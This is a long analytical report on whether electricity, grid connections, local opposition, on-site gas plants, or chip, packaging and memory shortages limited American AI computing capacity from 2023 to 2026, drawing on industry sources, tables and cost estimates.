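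| Tract, Arizona | $14 billion | Larger campus planned nearby |
| Diode Ventures, Peculiar, Missouri | $1.5 billion | No replacement recorded |
| Provident, Chesterton, Indiana | $1.3 billion | Proposal in neighboring Burns Harbor also withdrawn |
| DC Blox, near Richmond, Virginia | $500 million | Building a third of the size planned on the same site |
| Headwaters, Catlett Station, Virginia | $400 million | No replacement recorded |
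| Roundhouse, Cascade Locks, Oregon | $100 million | No replacement recorded |

Only one of the six blocked projects moved, but it accounted for nearly 80 percent of the blocked investment. The list shows where developers move their projects, but not where their customers go. A cloud company that would have rented the building in Missouri can rent one in Texas from somebody else, and no tracker would connect the two.

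National totals account for those moves, and by mid-2026 they showed no sign that local refusals were limiting growth. According to Vincent, data-center capacity in the main markets grew by 33.7 percent in a year, and capacity under construction grew by 24.8 percent. Tenants had already leased 80.4 percent of the space under construction. In May, Fortune (2026) put blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of one year's capital spending by the largest companies, and cited the credit-rating agency Moody's as saying that chip shortages were a more severe near-term constraint than opposition.

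Moving a project to another site takes longer as opposition spreads. If each application takes six months and local authorities approve half of them, a developer trying one site at a time will on average meet one refusal before an approval and lose six months. If they approve only a fifth, it will on average meet four refusals and lose two years. Applying in several places at once can save time, but it adds duplicate requests to the connection queues. A new site may also need its own grid study and substation, so a refusal delays a project most where connections are slow.

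Data centers have probably become less likely to win approval. Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups tracked by Data Center Watch rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot puts the number at 843 in the second quarter, with groups in every state except Hawaii. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments that restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one. Even Texas may become less welcoming. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

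Data center construction was at a record level in mid-2026, but most of those projects had received their permits before New York's order and the November votes. The record therefore doesn't show whether this wider opposition will limit national capacity. If the refusals of 2026 do reduce it, the effect should first appear in the data centers due in 2027 and 2028.

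## Paying to get power without waiting for the grid

A company that can't get a grid connection in time can often pay to avoid the wait. It can build its own power plant, buy a site that already has power, or agree to switch off servers when the grid is short of power. AI chips cost so much more than these options that the extra spending may hardly matter. If so, slow grid connections made AI somewhat more expensive without limiting how much of it could run.

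Epoch AI took roughly this position in a December 2025 newsletter titled *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, calling power "less of a bottleneck than you think" in the subtitle. Ostrovsky, who was still optimistic in July 2026, notes that the average inflation-adjusted American electricity price had stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. That fits his argument that generation stagnated because demand did. His price data end in 2024, though, so they are weak evidence of what happened once AI demand arrived.

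### Power's share of the bill

In the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that owning and running an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. That includes the chip's share of the building, network and staff. If the price of power doubled, the cost would rise to about $1.50.

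The ten cents an hour is plausible. Newkirk and colleagues allow 1,310 watts per H100, which implies an electricity price of 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable rate for a large American customer. Power would then be 7 percent of the chip's hourly cost. Elsewhere in the interview Patel says 10 to 15 percent, and newer chips do seem to fall in that range. At 7.6 cents, a 1 GW site running at full capacity would spend about $670 million a year on electricity, or $3.3 billion over five years. Building and equipping the site would cost roughly $25 billion, so electricity would be about 12 percent of the five-year total.

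Patel applies the same reasoning to power plants. A large, efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and he says a data center could pay as much as $3,500 while adding only a few cents to the hourly cost of each chip. For an H100, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $2,620, or six cents an hour if the owner writes the plant off over five years.

### One gigawatt, one year early

Whether the extra cost is worth paying depends on what the company loses by waiting. Suppose a data center with 1 GW of IT capacity could start a year earlier with its own gas plant than with a grid connection. The sum below uses these assumptions:

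- The owner rents out the computing for $10 billion a year, the low end of the $10 billion to $13 billion discussed in Patel's interview.
- The plant costs $5 billion, the typical figure given by Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, and is worthless once the grid connection arrives.
- Fuel and maintenance cost as much per kilowatt-hour as grid power. With cooling and losses the site draws 1.4 GW, so this comes to about $0.9 billion a year.

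If its chips have already arrived, a company that waits a year for the grid loses $10 billion in rental income and saves $0.9 billion in electricity. But a company that sees the delay coming can order its chips and finish its building a year later, losing only a year's profit. An H100 that costs $1.40 an hour and rents for $2 has a 30 percent margin, so the lost profit would be about $3 billion.

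| | Chips already delivered | Chips and building postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting a year | $9.1 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost of the plant | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Result of building the plant | $4.1 billion better off | $2 billion worse off |
| Time saved that would justify the plant | 6 to 7 months | 20 months |

A company with idle chips, as Microsoft said it had in autumn 2025, should therefore build a power plant even if it has to scrap the plant a year later. For a company that planned around the delay, the decision is closer than Patel suggests. Building is still the better choice if a grid connection is several years away, or if the owner can sell the equipment or keep it as backup.

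Holbrook and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, make the argument for on-site power look far stronger by counting what AI developers earn from their models instead of what the computing rents for. They say a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to pay for the plant in 20 days. But in March, Patel had estimated that Anthropic would need about 4 GW to earn another $60 billion a year, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Revenue per gigawatt may have risen since, but $100 billion looks more like the best case for a leading model than a typical return, and the argument for on-site power doesn't depend on it.

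### What a company can buy, and how soon

On-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power, mostly burns natural gas. The largest plants are combined-cycle, which use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam that drives a second turbine. They waste the least fuel but take the longest to build. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, while industrial turbines are small turbines designed for use on the ground. Reciprocating engines work like car engines and produce up to 20 MW each. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

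Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, compared the options at the end of 2025:

| Option | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | About $1,500 | Orders into 2028 and 2029 | 2 years or more |
| Aeroderivative turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Fast, with ordinary trucks and crews |
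| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger ones |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Not given | Weeks |

The combined-cycle price comes from Patel's interview. New turbines and engines usually take at least a year to arrive after they are ordered. Some developers shortened that wait by using rented or second-hand turbines, which are in limited supply.

By September 2026, turbine makers had sold all their production slots until after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The makers have been slow to expand partly because they remember the last boom, when General Electric shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001 and orders then collapsed. Pandey and colleagues report that its successor, GE Vernova, planned to raise output only to 24 GW a year and did not intend to enlarge its factories. Four Western companies make most of the turbine blades from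 rare alloys, and they would suffer badly if they expanded and AI demand then fell.

Buyers have turned to engines instead of turbines. Engines run cooler and need fewer special metals, and utilities seldom compete for them. Between late 2025 and September 2026, the number of manufacturers with orders for several hundred megawatts of data-center equipment rose from 12 to 22. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. These figures support Patel's reply to Elon Musk, who had complained that some turbine blades were unavailable until after 2030. Patel said that there are many other ways to make electricity and that a buyer can afford to be inefficient.

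Solar panels with batteries need neither gas nor an air permit for a turbine. Newkirk and colleagues found that they would often be the best choice once the value of starting to compute sooner is included, but companies have built little of this at scale. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries. Crusoe reported that the site was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, even with the grid as backup. At that rate it would be down for 70 hours a year, compared with an average of about six for the American grid.

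A solar site with no grid connection may also be unable to trip its breakers during a short circuit. A turbine or engine trips them by sending out a surge of five to ten times its normal current, but the electronics behind solar panels and batteries allow at most about twice the normal current. Holbrook and colleagues write that such a site has to buy extra rotating machines, called synchronous condensers, to supply the surge.

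### xAI's plants in Memphis and Southaven

xAI showed how fast on-site power can be. At its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, it rented 16 MW turbines that travel by truck and added 34 truck-mounted engine systems, according to Pandey and colleagues. Ostrovsky puts the site's size at 140 MW when it opened after 122 days. When more grid power arrived, xAI could keep the generators as backup.

The servers' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. These swings wear out the shafts of the turbines' generators, so xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the demand.

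The speed also had a downside for the neighbors. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers, in a 2025 analysis for TIME, found that nitrogen dioxide spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines. The gas can aggravate respiratory diseases.

In March 2025, xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. It put the power plant across the border in Southaven, on a former Duke Energy site that an affiliate bought in July. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment, without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

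SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 by late August 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW, and says Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to get as far. The chiller count measures cooling capacity, not available power. Still, the choice of location clearly saved xAI a long wait for a permit. Patel thinks that in hindsight Musk would have preferred Texas, where gas plants face fewer regulatory obstacles.

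### 75 GW ordered, about 3 GW running

By September 2026 many companies were following xAI. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centers on site. Buyers placed about 20 GW of those orders between April and June. Microsoft alone had signed for more than 5 GW during the year. Google, which had been the most reluctant of the large companies, was installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas. OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County was about to start running on more than 500 gas engines.

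Far less capacity was running than companies had ordered. Holbrook and colleagues give a figure of about 3 GW of IT capacity, which they describe in one place as already operating and in another as the total expected by the end of 2026. This figure can't be compared directly with orders, because a power plant needs more capacity than the servers it supplies. In Shackelford County, 2.3 GW of engines will supply 1.4 GW of servers. At that ratio, 3 GW of servers needs about 5 GW of generating capacity, so companies had ordered roughly 15 times as much as they were using.

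The grid still supplied most data centers. Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW of new American data center capacity in 2025 and expected about 13.6 GW in 2026. On-site projects would account for about a seventh of the two-year total even if all of them had opened in those years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

That forecast assumes most of the orders turn into working plants. Some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them, much as developers file connection requests for projects they may never build. Permits can be just as speculative. In Texas, one developer paid a $900 fee and received authorization for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days, but the authorization is not evidence that the project has tenants, money or equipment. Fermi, a startup planning a huge gas-powered campus in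 Texas, lost a prospective tenant's $150 million contribution to construction in December 2025. Fermi's shares fell 34 percent in a day, according to Latitude Media.

SemiAnalysis says it excludes such announcements and tracks orders project by project. But Patel's cost estimates and the order count both come from SemiAnalysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

### What buyers pay for an earlier date

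Turbine buyers have begun to sell their places in line. In the clearest public case, a buyer took over a delivery slot for 16 percent more than the fixed price, or 46 percent more with all costs included, according to Holbrook and colleagues. A buyer who takes over such a slot gets a turbine within about two years instead of five. At $1,700 per kilowatt, a 46 percent premium adds about $780, well within the extra $2,000 that Patel considers affordable.

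Holbrook and colleagues write that data centers with their own power plant commonly cost more than $20 million per megawatt. Digital Realty's average for a fully outfitted American data center was $13.3 million per megawatt. The power plant, at about $5 million per megawatt, accounts for most of the $6.7 million difference between these figures. The comparison is rough because the buildings differ.

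Bitcoin mines already have large grid connections, which makes them attractive to AI companies. Amazon leases the Black Pearl site in Texas from Cipher, a bitcoin miner, and CoreWeave's site in Denton is a mine that Core Scientific has been converting. The rent for these sites also pays for land, buildings and cooling, so it doesn't show what the power connection alone is worth. An existing connection also doesn't guarantee a quick opening, as the delays in Denton showed.

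Grid customers now pay more for certainty as well, but unlike paying for a turbine slot, this doesn't get them an earlier date for power. Utilities often ask for large deposits, or for a promise to pay for new generation whether or not the data center uses it. The developer Switch arranged a multibillion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back such promises, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

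### Data centers that cut back at the peak

Using less power for a few hours a year may be the cheapest way to avoid waiting for the grid. The 76 GW figure for spare capacity that Ostrovsky cites comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025). The study uses hourly data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that account for 95 percent of the country's peak demand.

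The study treats each area's highest recorded demand in summer and in winter as the most the grid can serve. It then adds a constant new load and cuts it back whenever the total would exceed that record. Suppose the record is 100 GW and new data centers draw 10 GW. When other customers use 85 GW, the data centers run at full power. When the others use 96 GW, the data centers have to drop to 4 GW. The researchers increased the new load in each area until these cuts added up to a chosen share of its maximum yearly use:

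| Share of yearly use cut | Room for new load | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A quarter of one percent of a year's electricity use equals 22 hours at full power. Since the cuts are spread over 85 hours, the average cut is about a quarter of the load. If a gigawatt of computing rents for $10 billion a year, the lost computing would be worth about $25 million a year. Waiting a year for the grid costs at least a hundred times as much, so any data center owner should gladly accept these terms.

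The 76 GW is more an upper limit than a forecast. Norris and colleagues leave out transmission limits, so an area could have room overall while the line to a particular site is full. They also ignore how quickly power plants can change their output. On the other hand, they don't count the reserves that grids keep above record demand as room for new load. Patel is more optimistic and thinks batteries and rarely used plants could free up 20 percent of the grid, or about 200 GW, but he concedes that the regulation "is not easy".

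Regulation and planning seem to be the main obstacles. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that utilities usually study a new data center as if it would draw its full load at the worst moment of the year. A developer who offers to cut back therefore gains nothing, because the study still calls for a new transformer or line. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could easily free up tens of gigawatts, but they expect it to spread slowly for commercial and regulatory reasons. The newsletter Hyperdimensional warns that customers might also find AI services slower or less reliable on very hot days, but says the tradeoff is worth making.

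Texas has gone furthest in writing the idea into binding rules. Since July 2026, its grid operator's rules have let flexible data centers connect at full size if the operator can reduce their draw when lines are overloaded. For example, a 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW at those times until the utility finishes the upgrades. Data centers that bring new generation can also connect at a larger size if they accept a limit on how much power they take from the grid.

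A few data centers also have real obligations to cut their power use. By May 2026, Texas regulators had approved two arrangements in which a data center draws on an existing power plant next door. One pairs a 760 MW data center with a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. Within 30 minutes of an instruction, both data centers must reduce their use or switch to backup, and the plants must send their full output to the grid. Google has cut non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska and the Southeast, and the California utility PG&E runs a pilot that connects flexible customers sooner. Together, these efforts amount to far less than 76 GW.

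### Permits, pipelines and spare engines

Building a plant avoids the wait for the grid but brings other delays. A gas plant needs an air permit, and the kind of permit depends on the plant's size. Under federal rules, most simple turbine and engine plants face a full review if they could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good pollution controls reaches that limit at about 259 MW. The limit is lower in areas with bad ozone pollution, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons a year. A plant with the same controls would reach that limit at about 26 MW.

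This limit caused the permit trouble at Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico. In November 2025 the developer applied for two separate turbine plants, each designed to stay just under 250 tons. One application asked for a limit of 248.9 tons. State officials said they couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold, and the developer lowered both to 245 tons. It withdrew the applications after about 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing. The fuel cells that replaced the turbines in its plans would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92 percent. But the state's supreme court paused the new permit proceeding in August 2026 and refused to lift the pause in September.

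The gas pipeline for the site was due in August 2026 but still had no approved route by then, and its builder moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May, a more optimistic forecast than SemiAnalysis's own in June, which was that the campus would have no power until 2029.

Pipelines are easier to build in Texas, where a line that stays within the state needs approval from only one main regulator. Even there, a nearby pipeline may have little gas to spare. The developer of the Nexus Hubbard campus applied for a permit for 5,230 MW of generation but had contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW.

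On-site plants are also less reliable than the grid, which can draw on thousands of generators when one fails. Astrid Atkinson, who used to work on reliability at Google, told the energy podcast Volts that fully off-grid gas needs a lot of spare equipment and exposes the owner to fuel prices and delivery problems. Pandey and colleagues describe a design for a 200 MW site with 26 engines of 11 MW each, or 286 MW in total. Normally 23 run at partial load, and the other three cover breakdowns and maintenance.

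This objection has become weaker as AI companies tolerate more interruptions. Meta aims for only 99 percent availability at many of its new data centers, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, and those centers have no backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Microsoft says it could forgo on-site generation in Atlanta because the local grid is so reliable. A company that accepts 88 hours of downtime could also accept the 85 hours of mostly partial cuts in the Duke study.

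### Why a small share of the cost doesn't settle it

An input can be cheap and still stop production if nobody will sell more of it. Patel's figures show that AI companies would pay double for electricity, but not that anyone can deliver it. Utilities don't sell earlier connections to the highest bidder, so the low price of grid power is a poor measure of how scarce connections are. In the example above, a company with idle chips should be willing to pay up to $9.1 billion to connect its 1 GW site a year sooner, but a utility can't accept that offer.

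The supply of equipment also limits how many companies can get power this way at once. When one developer buys another's turbine slot, the purchase changes who gets to run chips first but adds no turbines. High prices do eventually bring more supply, as the new engine makers show, but factories take time to expand, and on-site plants also need transformers and switchgear, which were already scarce. Holbrook and colleagues think this electrical equipment is becoming a bigger obstacle than the generators.

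The spending on on-site power is good evidence that grid power was hard to get, because companies would be unlikely to commit so much, even in stages, if utilities could connect them on time. Patel says on-site power almost always costs more than grid power, and that a large part of Google's $180 billion capital budget for 2026 was for deposits on turbines due in 2028 and 2029. At $1,700 per kilowatt, the 75 GW of orders would cost about $130 billion. In 2024, the think tank IFP had already called on-site generation the most viable way to power very large AI sites, because it expected new power lines and connections to take about ten years.

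But most of that money was for equipment that would arrive in 2027 or later. The orders show that companies expected a power shortage, but they don't show that power was already limiting total computing. A company that gets its own plant running in time is no longer short of power at that site, however much it paid. By the end of 2026, on-site plants could supply about 3 GW of servers, enough to run roughly 1.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs without waiting for the grid.

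## Whether chips were abundant

A company that runs its own power plant still needs chips. Electricity could have been the binding constraint on AI computing only if TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers were delivering more chips than data centers could switch on. From 2023 to 2026, some part of the chip supply chain was always short. Supply looked loosest in 2025, when the big cloud companies talked most about power.

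### The packaging shortage of 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and TSMC ran short of capacity for CoWoS, the packaging step that joins logic dies and memory. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that TSMC could meet about 80 percent of its customers' packaging needs and that the shortage would last about a year and a half. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce. In May 2024, SK Hynix said it had sold all it would make that year and nearly all of its 2025 output.

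TSMC could expand packaging fairly quickly because, as Patel points out, joining dies is much simpler than making them. The revenue shares in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) give a rough idea of the growth. The 2026 column also uses the company's October forecast of 44 percent revenue growth, reported by 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
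|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | $90 billion | $122 billion | $176 billion |
| Share from packaging and testing | About 8% | Slightly over 10% | Low teens |
| Implied packaging revenue | $7 billion | $12–13 billion | $21–23 billion |

If the forecasts hold, packaging revenue will have roughly tripled in two years. The number of packaged chips probably grew less, because packages were getting larger and more complex. Even this expansion didn't end the shortage. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that both CoWoS and TSMC's most advanced wafer capacity were still tight.

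### Did supply ease in 2025?

Some signs suggest that power did overtake chips as the bottleneck. H100 rental prices fell, Amazon ranked power above chips as a constraint, and Microsoft had chips in storage. But TSMC still couldn't fill all its customers' orders. On its January 2026 call, an analyst from Arete Research said the company had been short of capacity for AI customers since 2024, and C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, did not disagree.

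Google couldn't get as many of its own TPU chips as it wanted. Patel says Google raised its orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely because it had agreed to sell TPUs to Anthropic. When Google later asked for still more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. Google then had to put many Nvidia GPUs in its data centers because it didn't have enough TPUs to fill them.

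Nvidia had ordered earlier and made firmer commitments. By March 2026 it had about $90 billion of long-term supply contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to take more than 70 percent of TSMC's capacity by 2027 on the 3-nanometer process, which TSMC uses for the newest AI chips. Patel calls his account of Google's orders a narrative he built from supply-chain data, so the details are uncertain. But it explains how one company could have spare GPUs while another couldn't get the chips it wanted.

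### What cloud companies told TSMC

Over the autumn of 2025, Wei asked the large cloud companies whether their demand was real. He told investors in January 2026 that he had also asked about electricity. One cloud company told him it had been working on its power supply for five or six years and that the bottleneck was TSMC's silicon. Wei said he had also looked into turbines, nuclear plants, racks and cooling, and described the situation as "so far, so good".

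Later in the call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how many gigawatts of data centers TSMC's chips could support. "Still not enough," Wei said. He said the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply and "not the power consumption. Not yet."

That autumn, Microsoft was telling investors that it lacked space and power rather than processors. Wei didn't name the company he quoted, and it may have planned better than Microsoft. The two companies may also have been talking about different years, since Microsoft was explaining a shortage in 2025 and a conversation with TSMC about new factories concerns chips for 2028.

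A cloud company also has a reason to tell TSMC that power is no problem. If TSMC builds more factories, its customers get more chips, and TSMC bears much of the loss if demand disappears. Wei acknowledged this risk, calling himself "very nervous" about the investment and saying a careless decision would be a disaster for TSMC. He had his own reason to stress the shortage, because an analyst had just asked him about a possible AI bubble.

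TSMC's spending supports what Wei said. Its capital budget rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. 张 reports that by October the 2026 plan had risen to $60 billion to $64 billion. TSMC would be unlikely to spend that much if it thought customers would soon lack the power to run its chips. The spending is weaker evidence about conditions in 2025 and 2026, because a new factory takes two to three years to build. Wei said the money spent in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's.

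Elon Musk's position is less clear. He said at Davos in January 2026 that the world might soon make more chips than it could turn on. On TSMC's call earlier that month, the Goldman Sachs analyst had mentioned Musk's talk of a "chip wall". In October, TSMC confirmed that it was discussing Terafab, a chip factory that Musk plans to build. Patel says Musk wants it to produce a million wafers a month, more than any existing factory. Musk would have little reason to build such a factory if he expected a lasting surplus of AI chips, but he could believe that power is the limit now and chips will be later.

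### What it cost to rent a chip

No single price series covers the whole period. The table combines several kinds of price for one hour's use of an H100, from sources that measure different things:

| Date | Dollars per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 2023 | About 8 | Early peak |
| 2024 | About 2 | Long contract |
| 2025 | 2.99 | Lambda, list price |
| January 2026 | Just under 2 | General market rate |
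| March 2026 | 2.35 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | Up to 2.40 | Two- to three-year contract |
| March 2026 | 2.82 | Spot index |
| May 25, 2026 | 2.94 | Record for a financial product tied to rents |
| August 2026 | 3.29 | Runpod, list price |
| October 2026 | 3.99 | Runpod, list price |
| October 2026 | 3.99 | Lambda, list price |

The early peak, the one-year contract and the May record come from LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. The January rate is from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*, and the spot index is from SemiAnalysis. Patel gives the 2024 rate and the longer contracts. IntuitionLabs collected the list prices.

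The safest comparisons are between prices from the same seller. Lambda's price rose a third between 2025 and October 2026, and Runpod's rose 21 percent in two months. Amazon's price for H100s that customers book and pay for in advance rose 15 percent between August and October, from $5.19 to $5.97.

Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. Tunguz, citing the data company Ornn, reports that the price of a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later. Its premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80 over the same period, which means the H200's price rose by over 50 percent, from about $2.03 to $3.15.

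These indexes cover a thin market. Patel says that more than 98 percent of the computing that CoreWeave rents out is on contracts longer than three years, so a few desperate buyers can push up the price of the small remainder. The sources also disagree. Digital Citizen puts the B200 at just under $5 in January, more than double Ornn's figure for early March. The H100 product that LeoDex describes fell 3 to 9 percent after its May record.

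Because GPU prices are scattered, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines quotes from large clouds, smaller GPU clouds and online marketplaces with the firm's own surveys of contract prices. SemiAnalysis isn't neutral, since it sells price data and helps AI developers find GPUs to rent. Its *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. But the increases in public list prices don't depend on its surveys.

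Rental prices can help show whether a shortage was widespread, though not which input was missing. If a lack of power had idled a large share of new chips in 2025, customers should have competed harder for the chips already running, but H100 rental prices fell that year.

The power claim may still hold for the largest AI developers, which plausibly wanted thousands of Blackwell chips at one site and would have found scattered H100s a poor substitute. But that is a much narrower claim. Power or finished buildings may have limited a few companies with very large projects in 2025, while smaller customers could rent older chips for less than before.

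### Why an old chip can gain value

An old GPU normally loses value because new ones do more work for the money. In Patel's example, an H100 rents for $2 an hour in 2024. Each new generation of Nvidia chip does three or four times as much work for perhaps one and a half to two times the price. He reckons the H100 should therefore rent for about $1 an hour in 2026, when Blackwell is widely available, and $0.70 in 2027, after the next generation, Rubin, arrives in large numbers.

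This assumes that customers can get the new chips. If they can't, the most they will pay for an H100 depends on what they can earn with it, which can rise as models improve. Patel says GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, was better and cheaper to run than GPT-4, so the same H100 could produce more output and customers would pay more for the chip.

Suppose an H100 could earn an AI company $3 an hour with the older model and $6 with the newer one. If Blackwell chips were plentiful, the company still wouldn't pay much more than $1 an hour to rent an H100, because it could do the same work on a Blackwell for that price. If every Blackwell already had a customer, the company might pay up to $6. The newer model therefore raises the H100's rent only when newer chips are hard to get.

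The contracts Patel mentions fit this explanation. Owners were renting out two-year-old H100s at $2.40 an hour, which leaves 42 percent of the price after costs of about $1.40. Model releases also seem to have affected prices. According to Tunguz, every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rental prices. This is only a correlation, and major releases were frequent enough for some to coincide with price jumps by chance.

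### No spare wafers in 2026

At TSMC's annual meeting in June 2026, Wei told shareholders that it would be "a long time" before the company could meet customer demand. He also promised to keep prices stable (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). His remark to the press was milder, that supply was "a little bit tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He added that chipmaking equipment was also short because the equipment makers couldn't get enough parts.

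Wei's remarks about electricity also changed. In January he had said that power wasn't the bottleneck yet. *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June he listed power alongside chips, equipment and upstream suppliers. The headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026) puts power and chip capacity first among the bottlenecks. Wei may have changed his mind or been speaking more generally, but his June remarks don't support the idea that chips had become the only problem.

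Other signs of scarcity followed. In July, *Nvidia grappling with internal compute needs amid GPU shortages* (Liang, 2026) reported that Nvidia said it didn't have enough chips for its own use. Nvidia trains models on its own GPUs and can't sell the ones it keeps, so the shortage may partly reflect a choice to serve customers first. In August, *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals* (Liu, 2026) reported that chip designers were saying good technology and a low price no longer won them orders unless they had also secured manufacturing capacity.

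TSMC was growing fast during this shortage. In January it forecast that its 2026 revenue would rise by nearly 30 percent, and by October it expected about 44 percent. Wei said then that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. One was an additional 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. The second factory in Arizona was due in the third quarter of 2027.

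On December 4, TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory in Arizona, with several of its largest customers in the audience. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said she couldn't resist asking for a few more wafers. *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」* (何, 2026) reports that TSMC's Wei answered that he had none left. He blamed the toolmakers ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, whose leaders were also there. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) takes its title from a joke Wei made at their expense.

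Everybody at the ceremony wanted to show strong demand, so they were unlikely to voice doubts about it. An index of American chip shares had just fallen 6.4 percent because investors feared that AI demand was slowing. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* had already described tool shortages during TSMC's expansion, which is consistent with the remarks about tools.

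Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, also attended. Broadcom helps Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic design their own AI chips, and over three years it had become one of TSMC's three largest customers. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that Broadcom was short of optical parts and circuit boards as well as wafers, and forecasts that wafer and packaging supply will stay tight through 2027 and 2028. So more wafers alone might not have given Broadcom many more finished chips.

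Wafer prices don't fully reflect how scarce wafers are, because TSMC doesn't sell its remaining supply to the highest bidder. In Arizona, Wei said he had to think of all his customers and couldn't give everything to one of them. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to ordinary processors over AI chips because it expects demand for ordinary processors to be steadier. A chip designer's priority therefore depends heavily on how early it ordered and how much TSMC trusts its forecasts.

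### Memory makers raised their prices

Memory makers raised prices sharply. Patel estimated in March 2026 that ordinary memory had gone from $3 or $4 per gigabyte to about $12, and he expected the price to double or triple again. He also expected the four largest cloud companies to spend roughly $600 billion on capital investment in 2026, and estimated that about 30 percent of it, or $180 billion, would go to memory. That figure includes Nvidia's markup on the memory inside its GPUs.

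The memory shortage began with a slump in 2023, when manufacturers lost money and stopped building factories. Demand then grew, partly because AI models that reason at length have to keep more text in memory while they work. When manufacturers started building again, they faced a wait of about two years, so Patel expected little new output before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, AI companies mostly had to outbid phone and PC makers for memory.

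Making high-bandwidth memory uses wafer area that could supply memory for many phones, because it takes three to four times as much area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers could use the same wafer area to make 240 to 320 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 20 to 27 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each.

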